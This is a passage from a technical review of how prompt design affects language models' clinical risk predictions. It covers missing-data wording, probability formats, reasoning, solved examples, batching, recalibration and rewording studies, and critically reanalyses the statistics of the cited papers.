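A prompt that leaves out an empty field relies on the model to notice the omission. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this skill on non-medical material, using poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth deleted, and asked what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, on a task that a short program could do perfectly.

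Three of the models also received copies with the words "missing line" wherever a line had been deleted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of their input, and Fu and colleagues think the models did worse without the marker because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the marker also shows the model exactly where to look.

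These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. A patient's list of fields is also much shorter than most of Fu's documents, though the model has no complete original to compare it with. The experiment is still a reason to write "not measured" instead of leaving a field out, since doing so takes only a few words.

*Mind the data gap*, a study in which ten models read lists of laboratory results, compared four ways of handling missing tests on 5,000 patients and three outcomes. The prompts left missing tests out, marked them as missing, added an instruction about them, or combined the marks with the instruction. The effects went in different directions for different models, and the calibration error of Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, rose by more than half. The researchers suggested that larger models benefit from prompts that mention missing tests,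 but most of the regression coefficients behind that suggestion were not statistically significant.

In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, a later version of the work, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) looked more closely at one outcome, death. They gave the models measurements from the first 48 hours of 500 emergency admissions to a coronary care unit, taken from the Boston database MIMIC-IV, and asked for the probability that the patient would die. The models were four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, plus Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. Each model answered five times per patient.

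The prompts either omitted missing tests or marked each one "Not measured". Two further versions added instructions. One told the model to analyse why tests were missing and whether this might be informative. The other told it that a missing test reflects a doctor's decision that the patient is stable and should be treated as protective.

The group scored the answers with log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If a model puts the risk of death at 20% and the patient survives, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the patient dies, it is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Lower is better, and answering 50% for everyone gives 0.693.

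| Model | Left out | Marked | Asked why | Told it is protective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.640 | 0.617 | 0.788 | 0.516 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.595 |

Marking missing values as "Not measured" changed the average loss by at most 0.023, which is within the margin of error. The label shifted individual predictions, but not reliably towards the actual outcome. Asking the models to work out why tests were missing worsened the predictions of the four largest. Larger Qwen3 models tended to raise their risk estimates in response, as if a missing test were a bad sign.

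The table also allows a second check on whether larger models benefit. Among the Qwen3 models, marking improved the loss by about 0.02 for the smallest and the largest, and slightly worsened it for the two in between. Adding the instruction to treat gaps as protective improved the loss by a further 0.211, 0.126, 0.108 and 0.083, from the smallest model to the largest, so the larger models gained less. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't support the earlier suggestion.

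That instruction helped every model and cut Qwen3 14B's calibration error from 0.260 to 0.177. But the improvement may have little to do with missing tests. The smallest model's calibration error was 0.544 when the prompt left the gaps out. Predictions that are too low can miss by 54 points on average only if more than half of the patients die, so its estimates must have been far too high. Any instruction that lowers such estimates will reduce the loss. A fairer test would compare the instruction with a sentence that doesn't mention missing tests, such as "most patients on this unit survive".

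As a baseline, the group trained logistic regression on up to 2,699 patients, filling each gap with the average value. Adding missingness indicators improved its log-loss from 0.579 to 0.518, which is good evidence that the gaps were informative. But even with the indicators, its calibration error was 0.276. This is odd because ordinary logistic regression produces predictions whose average is close to the observed rate. The researchers may have given deaths extra weight in training, which is common when deaths are rare and inflates the predicted risks. If so, it matters little that Qwen3 14B beat this baseline.

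Of Zhu and colleagues' intensive-care patients, who came from the same database, 12.6% died. If the death rate in the coronary care unit was similar, predicting a 12.6% risk for every patient there would give a log-loss of 0.38, better than every result in the table.

Kobayashi and colleagues also divide a model's error into two parts: the error that would remain with the best possible prompt, which only a different or further trained model could reduce, and the extra error from using a worse prompt, which better wording or solved cases can reduce. The division is helpful, but the two parts don't add up to the total error as the paper's theorem states. If the true risk is 10%, the best prompt gives 20% and the actual prompt gives 40%, the total error is 0.226, but the parts are 0.037 and 0.092. The proof averages the second part over the true risk, while the formula averages it over the best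 prompt's answer. This doesn't affect the measured results.

Solved cases from the same unit had mixed effects. With 50 cases and the protective instruction, the smallest model's log-loss fell to 0.391, while Qwen3 14B did worse than with no cases. Several models became overconfident about very ill patients who survived.

### Filling the gap with an old value

Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of writing gaps in a series of measurements. They either wrote "nan" (short for "not a number") and explained the term in the prompt, or repeated the patient's previous value. If the invented man had missed last year's appointment, his systolic pressures would read "131, nan, 148" with the first method and "131, 131, 148" with the second.

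Among the COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, GPT-4's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.623 when missing values were written as "nan" and 0.736 when they were filled in with repeated values. Among the intensive-care patients it was 0.608 and 0.627, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. The Wuhan difference is larger, but these prompts left out units and reference ranges, and GPT-4 often gave no usable answer to them. Part of the gain could therefore come from GPT-4 answering more often when the record looked complete.

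Zhu and colleagues conclude that filling gaps matters somewhat but that more study is needed on whether it is necessary, which seems fair. They did not test plain words such as "not measured" in this experiment, and these may work better than an abbreviation.

Repeating old values causes problems that may not show up in AUROC. It makes one measurement look like several and hides how often doctors repeated the test, which may itself be informative. A sequence like "131, 131, 148" also makes it look as if the patient's blood pressure was stable and then suddenly rose, when nobody knows what it was in the middle year. And the method can't supply a value for a test the patient has never had.

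### Checking whether the gap matters

Some missing items can't change the decision. In *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), an emergency physician's study of six clinical scores, a language model sorts each item in a doctor's note into present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculates every total still possible given the unknown items. One of the six scores, the HEART checklist for chest pain, rates 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. A patient with two points and an unknown troponin (a blood marker of heart damage worth up to two points) could score 2 to 4, which might be low or moderate risk, so the code requests the troponin result. It doesn't request one for a patient with no other points, who would be low risk whatever the result.

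The same calculation works for the invented man with a 20% threshold. If his diabetes status is unknown, the Pooled Cohort Equations give 23% or 40%, both above the threshold. If his smoking status is unknown, they give 14% or 23%, so somebody should ask him whether he smokes before doing anything else. Similarly, PREVENT put him above or below its 10% cut-off depending on a kidney result missing from his row.

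On 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, Vera Zúñiga found that this method placed 99.4% in the right category with 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every gap was equally accurate but took 1.78 questions per case. When the code treated unknown items as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2% and 8.5% of patients were placed in too low a risk group. Half of the synthetic cases had an undetermined category by design, which is close to the proportion in real case reports. Of 584 real reports, only 52% contained enough information to settle the category, and for HEART only 13% did.

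Language models don't reliably make this check. In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), they were almost perfect at clinical scores when the information was complete, but often gave a verdict when missing items left the result undetermined. Warnings mostly changed how often they declined to answer overall, and did not make them better at identifying the undetermined cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better in Vera Zúñiga's study, where it could question a simulated doctor. It committed to an answer too early in only 0.2% of cases when the doctor's answers were cooperative, and in 2.7% when they were unreliable. A prompt that demands only a percentage gives a model no chance to ask questions.

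### Rules for writing a missing field

No study has compared all the possible wordings, so these rules rest partly on the experiments above and partly on keeping the facts straight.

1. Fix the list of fields in advance and give every patient a line for each, so that no field disappears without a trace.
2. Write "no" only where somebody has checked. Elsewhere, give the actual situation in words, such as "not measured", "not asked", "result pending" or "not included in this summary". Avoid blanks, zeros and "nan".
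3. Never write a typical value as if it were the patient's own. An old result can go in with its date.
4. Give the reason for a gap if the record contains it. Don't tell the model that missing tests are reassuring unless the hospital's own outcomes show that they are.
5. For a field that a calculator also uses, work out the estimate with the lowest and highest plausible values. If they fall on different sides of the threshold, get the measurement before asking for a risk.
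6. Check the prompt on real incomplete records, and compare predicted with observed risk separately for patients with and without each field.

For the invented man, with two common gaps added and his cholesterol now a year old, the list might look like this:

> - Age: 58 years
> - Sex: male
> - Systolic blood pressure: 148 mmHg
> - Total cholesterol: 5.9 mmol/L (one year ago, not repeated since)
> - HDL cholesterol: 1.1 mmol/L (one year ago, not repeated since)
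> - Smoking status: current smoker
> - Takes blood-pressure medication: yes
> - Diabetes: no (blood test)
> - Kidney function: not measured
> - Family history of early heart disease: not asked

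## Asking for the risk and reading the answer

After listing a patient's values, the prompt writer has to choose which event to ask about, the form of the answer, whether the model reasons before answering, whether it sees solved examples, and how many patients go into each prompt. These choices usually have a modest effect on how well a model ranks patients, but some of them halve or double the number it classes as high-risk.

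### Naming the event, the period and the population

"What is this man's cardiovascular risk?" is too vague because it doesn't specify which events count or over how many years. Framingham and PREVENT count different events, and a language model's training text probably contains both definitions. The question should list the events and give the period.

The prediction period needs a clear start as well as an end, and the record should stop where the period starts. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, predicted death in hospital from what the hospital knew 24 hours after admission. They removed the diagnosis codes that staff assign at discharge, because a final diagnosis can reveal how the stay went. "Death in hospital" can also mislead as an outcome, since a patient who dies at home the day after discharge counts as a survivor. "Death within 30 days of admission" avoids this problem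 if the hospital can trace deaths at home.

The population matters because a score can't be calibrated to two groups with different event rates at once. A trained model picks up the average risk from its training data, but a language model has to get it from the prompt or guess. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, therefore began each prompt by telling the model that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018. For the invented man, the equivalent is his country and whether he has already had a heart attack or stroke. The calculators are meant for people who haven't, and his row doesn't cover it. If the clinic has checked, the question could be:

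> This man is a patient at a general practice in Belgium and has never had a heart attack or stroke. What is the probability, in percent, that he will have a heart attack or a stroke, or die of coronary heart disease, within ten years of today? Reply with one number to one decimal place.

### Yes or no, a word or a percentage

A yes/no question is the easiest to score but can be the least useful. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the notes from the first 24 hours that patients with acute kidney failure spent in intensive care. They told it to answer "Yes" if the notes suggested a risk of death in hospital and "No" otherwise. GPT-4o answered "Yes" for 93% of the patients who died, but "No" for only 13% of those who survived.

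The researchers tested equal numbers of deaths and survivors, but in the full group of 4,714 admissions, only 910 patients died. If GPT-4o had answered "Yes" at the same rates for deaths and survivors in the full group, it would have done so for about 88% of admissions, and four out of five of those patients would have been survivors. The wording of the question partly explains this. Almost anyone in intensive care with kidney failure is at some risk of dying, so "Yes" is a fair answer.

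A category such as "low" or "high" carries a little more information, but nobody knows where the model draws the lines. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models put probability words in much the same order as people do, but interpret them with inflated probabilities. Human readers then add their own interpretation. According to Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, patients vary widely in how they understand words like "rare" and "common", and often differ from the official definitions. (On the European Commission's scale for medicines, a "common" side effect is one that affects 1% to 10% of users.)

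Asking the model for a percentage lets the clinic choose its own threshold, change it later and compare the predictions with what happened. This is the best default, even though the percentages need correcting.

### Two ways to get a probability

A stated probability is a figure the model writes in its answer, such as "20%". The alternative is to ask for one word and calculate the figure from the model's token probabilities. Before writing each token, or word fragment, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the question is whether the invented man will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.18 and "No" 0.72. The rest goes to other tokens, which the calculation ignores:

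$$r = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.72} = 0.20$$

Strictly speaking, this is the probability that the model will write "Yes", which need not be the probability of a heart attack. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, make the distinction in their subtitle: "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". (Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate that a patient has a disease before any test.)

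The calculation also requires access to the model's token probabilities. *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared token probabilities with stated ones in six open models, because Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not provide token probabilities at the time. Every question had two possible answers. Four of the five datasets were medical exam questions, and the fifth asked about details such as marital status and smoking in the notes of 200 patients. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated probabilities did in all but one case, and the gap was wider for small models. The stated probabilities were mostly multiples of ten, and some models gave an answer and then put its probability below 50%.

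Exam questions have one right answer, so a model that knows it should be close to 100% sure. But two men with identical medical records can differ in whether they have a heart attack over the next ten years. Cruz and colleagues tested models on this kind of uncertainty using census records. They had 17 models estimate from ten facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 160,000 people in the test set. The table gives results for four models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

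| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Token probabilities ranked people slightly better, as in Gu's study, but stated probabilities were usually closer to the true rates. Cruz and colleagues found that instruction training pushes token probabilities towards 0 and 1 even when the outcome is very uncertain. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE that rounds to zero after training on 1.5 million people.

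Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, show why stated probabilities rank people less well. They asked two open-weight models to state the risk of in-hospital death for 3,228 intensive-care patients, without letting the models reason first. Seven values made up 75.3% of gpt-oss-120b's stated probabilities and 86.5% of Qwen3-14B's, and a single value accounted for about a third of each model's answers. Patients who share a value can't be ranked against each other. By contrast, the token probabilities of gpt-oss-120b took 1,375 different values.

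For a clinic that needs a ranked list, token probabilities are the better choice if they are available. If a doctor will read the percentage, a stated probability is usually less wrong, but neither can be trusted without checking it against outcomes.

### Answering at once or reasoning first

Letting a model reason before it answers makes its token probabilities less useful as risk estimates. When Jang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b reason before answering yes or no, it put at least 99.98% probability on one of the two answers for every patient, so the score gave little more information than a yes or no.

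The cause was often that the model had already stated a verdict in its reasoning. In 71.7% of cases, gpt-oss-120b ended its reasoning with a statement such as "this patient is likely to die" and then repeated it in the answer. Qwen3-14B did this in 44.1% of cases. The reasoning also tended to be one-sided. Jang and colleagues give an example from another dataset in which one response lists only signs of deterioration and predicts death, while another response about the same patient lists only signs of recovery and predicts survival.

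They then added one sentence telling the models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding. To get a graded score, they sampled ten answers per patient and used the share that predicted death. Calibration error fell from 0.236 to 0.205 for gpt-oss-120b and from 0.583 to 0.575 for Qwen3-14B, with little change in AUROC. These gains are small, but the sentence is easy to add.

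A stated probability works better when a model reasons before answering, since the model can still write 30% at the end. Jang and colleagues used stated probabilities when they tested models such as GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on.

Reasoning gives doctors something to check, but a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a good prediction. Two clinicians rated explanations for 30 patients on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.68, and TRIAGE, a small model that Jang and colleagues trained to set out the case for each outcome, averaged 4.48. But TRIAGE ranked patients better on the full dataset, with an AUROC of 0.873 against 0.839 for GPT-5.1.

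### Solved examples

Adding a few past patients with known outcomes to the prompt seems likely to help, particularly if they resemble the new patient, and in some studies it has. For example, GPT-4 did better when Zhu and colleagues added two averaged cases. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

The study used discharge summaries of patients with 11 types of cancer, from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data, to predict death within 90 days of discharge. The test set had 5,666 records and 912 deaths (16%). Qwen3-8B was asked to answer with one word for survival or another for death, and its token probabilities gave the risk score. Some prompts also included five past patients with known outcomes, either the most similar ones or five chosen at random. The figures below are averages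 over the 11 cancers, and a patient counts as predicted to die if the score is at least 50%.

| Prompt | AUROC | Predicted to die | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone, first wording | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Summary alone, second wording | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| Second wording plus five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
| Second wording plus five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |

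The examples raised accuracy but made the ranking worse, and similar patients were hardly better as examples than random ones. Accuracy rose because Qwen3-8B had been predicting far too many deaths and the examples made it predict fewer. Predicting survival for every patient would have been 83.6% accurate. Zhan and colleagues reached 86.5% without examples by fitting a separate threshold for each cancer to the second prompt's scores, but this predicted death for only 9% of patients and missed more of those who died.

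Qwen3-8B gave the new patient a higher risk when more of the five example patients had died, even when the examples were chosen at random and their deaths had nothing to do with that patient. When the examples were similar patients, the number of deaths among them affected its answer almost as much as its own reading of the summary did (0.43 against 0.55, in standardised units). Those five outcomes alone predicted the new patient's outcome with an AUROC of 0.72, but the summary alone was a much better predictor.

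The examples also lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 to about 16,000 tokens, and the added length alone may have hurt performance. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also did worse with examples, though by a smaller margin. The results may not apply to short rows like the invented man's, where five examples would add only a few hundred words.

A handful of examples also cannot show a realistic death rate. With five patients and a true rate of 16%, the closest rates the prompt can show are 0% (no deaths) and 20% (one death). At a true rate of 2.6%, the prompt would need about 38 examples to include one death in the right proportion.

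### GPT-5.3 on 435 brain haemorrhages

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of asking about the same patients. The group had records of 1,451 adults admitted to intensive care at three hospitals with a spontaneous brain haemorrhage. The benchmark was an XGBoost model they had trained earlier on 1,016 of these patients. The other 435 were the test set, of whom 86 (just under 20%) died in hospital.

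Each record had 18 fields from admission, including pupil size, level of consciousness and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. In March 2026 the group submitted the test records to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and asked for each patient's probability of death, from 0.00 to 1.00. One prompt was zero-shot, one included solved examples, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one did both. The last column gives the threshold at which each method's sensitivity and specificity were about equal.

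| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% | Specificity at 50% | Patients at or above 50% | Balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.581 | 0.951 | about 70 | 16% |
| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 0.965 | 0.560 | about 240 | 86% |
| Examples | 0.861 | 0.988 | 0.380 | about 300 | 86% |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 0.895 | 0.671 | about 190 | 74% |
| Reasoning | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.649 | about 200 | 88% |

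The four prompts ranked patients about equally well, and all were significantly worse than XGBoost. With only 86 deaths in the group, the gap of 0.013 between the best and worst prompt is too small to show that either ranks patients better. But the number of patients with a predicted risk of 50% or more ranged from about 190 to 300, depending only on the prompt.

Kuo and colleagues describe the thresholds in the last column as the best ones according to the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. That can't be right, because a threshold of 50% scores higher than the reported one for the zero-shot prompt (0.525 against 0.516 at 86%) and for both prompts with reasoning. The thresholds are useful mainly as a sign of how high ChatGPT's risk estimates were.

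The group did not formally analyze calibration and warns against reading the thresholds as direct evidence of miscalibration, but their numbers allow a rough check. At the 86% threshold, the zero-shot prompt had a sensitivity of 0.756 and a specificity of 0.760, which puts about 149 patients at or above the threshold. ChatGPT gave each of them a risk of at least 86%, but only 65 (44%) died, a gap far too large to be chance. For XGBoost, about 50 of the 67 patients with a predicted risk of at least 50% died, which is consistent with its predictions.

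The comparison between prompts has several weaknesses:

- All the solved examples were patients who had died. Given how closely Qwen3-8B followed the outcomes in Zhan's examples, this could easily explain why specificity fell from 0.560 to 0.380. A mix of deaths and survivors might have had a different effect.
- The website doesn't show exactly which version of the model is answering, and OpenAI can change it at any time. Nobody can rerun the experiment on the same model.
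- Each prompt ran once, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.
- All 435 patients went into a single prompt.

Kuo and colleagues also had ChatGPT rank the 18 fields by importance, and compared this with how much each field contributed to XGBoost's predictions. The rank correlations were between 0.32 and 0.47. ChatGPT rated the movement part of the coma scale highly, but that field was near the bottom for XGBoost. ChatGPT wasn't necessarily wrong, because muscle power in each limb was also among the fields, and a trained model may rely on one of several overlapping fields and hardly use the others.

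### Many patients in one prompt

Sending patients in a batch saves money because the instructions go out once instead of hundreds of times. When Kuo and colleagues did this, they got back 435 rows in the right order, each with a valid number. But the other patients in the batch become part of the prompt, so a moderately ill man may get a different risk estimate depending on whether the rows above his describe people in comas or people who are nearly well.

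*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, October 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, though it isn't medical. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models a list of 2,000 short items, such as arithmetic problems or sentences with a positive or negative tone, and asked which of two labels applied to most of them. The correct label always applied to 55% of the items. The researchers changed only the order of the items.

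Accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst order of the items for every model, and by about 90 points for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models usually did best when the majority items came first. The effect was still visible with 100 items, and telling the models to process every item did not reliably help. In 72% of the 222 written-out chains of reasoning behind wrong answers, the model mostly worked from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200 items.

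A model that must write a number for each patient can't skip rows as easily, so Chen's results probably overstate the problem for risk prediction. Kuo and colleagues used only one row order, so their study can't show whether the patient in row 400 got the same attention as the patient in row 4. ChatGPT can write and run a short program when it receives a table. If it did so here, one formula produced all the scores, and the study tested that formula instead of the model's reading of each patient. Kuo and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

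Putting one patient in each prompt is safer until somebody tests batches of patients directly. It also makes each estimate reproducible without the rest of the batch.

### One answer or an average

Averaging several stated percentages, as Han and colleagues did, does not correct answers that are consistently too high. Five answers around 35% average to about 35% even if the true risk is 12%.

Another method is to sample yes/no answers and count the "Yes" replies, but this requires many model calls. With ten samples, only eleven scores are possible. With 30 samples and a true "Yes" rate of 20%, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Jang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b needed around 30 sampled answers per patient before this method achieved a higher area under the precision-recall curve than asking the model once to state a probability.

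Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per patient. Because many patients end up with the same count of each answer, they added the token probabilities, which OpenAI's API returned for the ten most likely tokens. They then used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers, in this case "death", "survival" or both. The method aims for a set that includes the true outcome 90% of the time.

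It reached 90.4% overall, but 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for survivors. The overall figure depends on having equal numbers of each group. In the full cohort, where 19.3% died, the same rates would give about 85%, below the target.

### Correcting the percentages with local outcomes

Lee and colleagues' model illustrates the main problem with zero-shot percentages. MedJev has 9 billion parameters and returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. For death in hospital, its AUROC was 0.926, against 0.902 for XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 local patients. But the average risk it predicted was 31.2%, when only 2.6% of patients died. (Lee and colleagues had adapted MedJev on notes from the same Boston hospital, and don't say whether they left out the test patients. The model they started from, without either their training or its earlier fine-tuning, had an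 AUROC of 0.899 and was even further off on the percentages.)

The usual remedy is recalibration, which means adjusting the percentages to match what happened to local patients. Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b. If p is the model's probability and p′ the corrected one, then:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The correction does not change the AUROC as long as b is positive.

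Suppose the invented man's clinic runs its prompt on 200 former patients whose ten-year outcomes it knows, and the model gives only two different answers.

| Model's answer | Patients | Had the event | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 20% | 100 | 6 | 6% |

An answer of 50% has odds of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so a is the logarithm of the observed odds in that group, ln(20/80) = −1.39. In the other group, the log odds are −1.39 for the model's answer and ln(6/94) = −2.75 for the observed rate, which gives b = (−2.75 + 1.39)/(−1.39) ≈ 0.98. Since b is close to 1, the correction amounts to dividing the odds by four. If the model puts the invented man's risk at 35%, the correction lowers his odds from 0.54 to about 0.135 and his risk to 12%, which moves him from well above a 20% threshold to well below it. With real data the answers take many values, and logistic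 regression finds a and b.

A correction based on 200 patients is rough. If 6 of 100 patients have the event, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%.

Lee and colleagues report that 50 patients were enough to cut MedJev's calibration error for hospital deaths from 0.286 to about 0.03. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only 2% to 3% of patients died. A model that predicted 0% for everybody would have a calibration error of 0.026, and a random sample of 50 patients would include about one death. With 200 patients, the errors on the yes/no outcomes ranged from 0.014 to 0.064, so the 0.007 for hospital deaths highlighted in the abstract probably needed a larger sample.

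A correction is also valid only for the conditions in which the clinic fitted it. Han and colleagues' results imply different corrections for Britain and Korea. Changing the prompt's wording cut the deaths predicted by Zhan's model from 69% to 36% of patients, so a clinic that edits its prompt has to recalibrate. It also has to recalibrate for a new model version, which is a good reason not to use a website where the version can change without notice.

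The need for outcome data weakens the case for zero-shot prediction, because a hospital that has collected the data could train a model instead. In Lee and colleagues' tests of predicting hospital admission, XGBoost matched MedJev's AUROC after training on about 100 patients when the prediction was made two hours after arrival in the emergency department, and about 200 when it was made at triage. For readmission within 30 days, a trained model needed about 1,000 patients.

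The language model predicted death in hospital better than either trained model tested, even when those models were trained on 1,000 patients. But recalibration takes the most data for rare outcomes like this one. At a death rate of 2.6%, a hospital needs the records of about 770 patients to see 20 deaths.

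## How rewording, reordering and irrelevant details change the prediction

After a clinic has corrected its percentages against local outcomes, it still needs each patient to get the same estimate regardless of how the record is worded. Researchers check this with a perturbation test, in which they change a prompt's wording or order, keep the clinical facts the same and measure how the prediction changes. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which changing the prompt moves a patient across the risk threshold. If researchers rewrite the prompts for 1,000 patients once each, and 40 patients rise above a 20% threshold while another 40 fall below it, the flip rate is 8%, even though the number of high-risk patients hasn't changed.

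Few of the published tests use coded records like the invented man's. Many use exam questions or written cases, which have far more words to change, so their results don't apply directly to prompts made from coded records.

### Which changes should matter

Before calling a model unstable, a researcher has to decide whether the edit should have changed the estimate. The Pooled Cohort Equations give a rough answer for the invented man, again assuming he is white.

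| Change to the text | His ten-year risk afterwards | Should a model's estimate move? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking comes before blood pressure | 23% | No |
| "Smokes" becomes "is a current smoker" | 23% | No |
| His favourite season is added | 23% | No |
| "Man" becomes "woman" | 14% | Yes, a lot |
| "White" becomes "African American" | 28% | Disputed |
| His clinic becomes a "safety-net clinic", which treats people whatever their insurance | 23% | Perhaps a little |

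A model that ignored the change from "man" to "woman" would be wrong by about nine percentage points. Race is harder to judge, because the Pooled Cohort Equations include it and PREVENT, their replacement, leaves it out. Neither equation includes the type of clinic, but it does carry some information about how poor the patient is. Poorer people have more heart attacks than richer people with the same blood pressure, and the British calculator QRISK3 has a field for how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. In the clinic row, the size of the change in the prediction therefore matters more than whether the prediction changes at all.

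Researchers can also test whether a model's prediction changes when it should. A heart rate of 120 instead of 89, for example, should raise the predicted risk of death. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) changed one fact at a time (age, sex, ethnicity or one of six vital signs) in the admission notes of 1,001 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-IV database, and in short template texts that contained only those nine facts. Eight models then predicted death and length of stay zero-shot. The models differed substantially in how consistently and proportionally they responded, and the usual performance measures did not reveal these differences.

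Deciding which response is right takes medical judgement, and the *DeVisE* scale for blood pressure is questionable. It puts systolic pressures of 140 or more in its most severe class, along with pressures of 70 or less. In intensive care, low pressure is much more dangerous than high pressure, and SAPS II, a standard score for predicting hospital deaths there, gives zero points to any pressure from 100 to 199. A model that predicted the same risk at 110 and 148 would be consistent with SAPS II but fail the *DeVisE* test.

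### Rewording the question

The most direct evidence about zero-shot risk scores comes from the cancer study by Zhan and colleagues, in which rewording the question cut the share of patients predicted to die from 69% to 36%. The prediction must have changed for about a third of patients or more, although the AUROC changed by only 0.03.

The new wording does not appear to have lowered every patient's score by the same amount, so a clinic probably could not correct for it with one adjustment. It raised accuracy from 30.7% to 71.3% for liver cancer, but only from 29.1% to 39.2% for pancreatic cancer. It also ranked patients better in ten of the eleven cancers, so it improved the predictions as well as shifting the scores.

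Models sometimes give no answer when a question is reworded. *Revisiting the MIMIC-IV Benchmark* (2025) wrote patient data out as text and tested two zero-shot prompts for predicting death. With one of them, Llama 2 left 69% of the questions unanswered, while the medical model Meditron answered every one. Both models are old, and current ones rarely leave so many questions unanswered.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, measured a milder version of the same problem on 100 medical exam questions. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, gave valid responses to 98–99% of the original questions, about 96% after a program replaced words with synonyms, and 93–95% after it changed the sentence structure.

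This is weak evidence about medical judgement, because the paper's conclusion treats the response rates as accuracy and some of the rewording changed the meaning. In one example, "auscultation", which means listening to the body, became "stethoscope". The paper also prints a failure in which the prompt asked for JSON with a field called "answer", but after the rewording the model gave the right diagnosis in a field called "My answer is". A program that reads the "answer" field would have recorded no diagnosis for that patient.

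### Rewording the case

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study by the same first author, with better controls. It used GPT-4o-mini to reword each of 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections in ten set ways, such as spelling out abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or recasting the question.

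Checking that a reworded case still describes the same patient is difficult. Software that scores the similarity of texts rates "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as almost identical. The group therefore used models trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, and kept a rewording only if it and the original implied each other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the remaining rewordings, leaving 1,761 of the 2,000.

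Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered every version. The researchers took the option with the highest token probability as the answer, which avoids the randomness of generated text, so only the wording could change the answer. Depending on the model and the collection, 7% to 17% of rewordings did so. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

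The changes were concentrated in certain questions. If every question had the same 10% chance of a changed answer on each of about nine rewordings, the rate would vary between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The published standard deviations are mostly around 0.20, so some questions had many changed answers and others none. Risk estimates probably behave similarly, because a small shift matters only for patients already close to the threshold.

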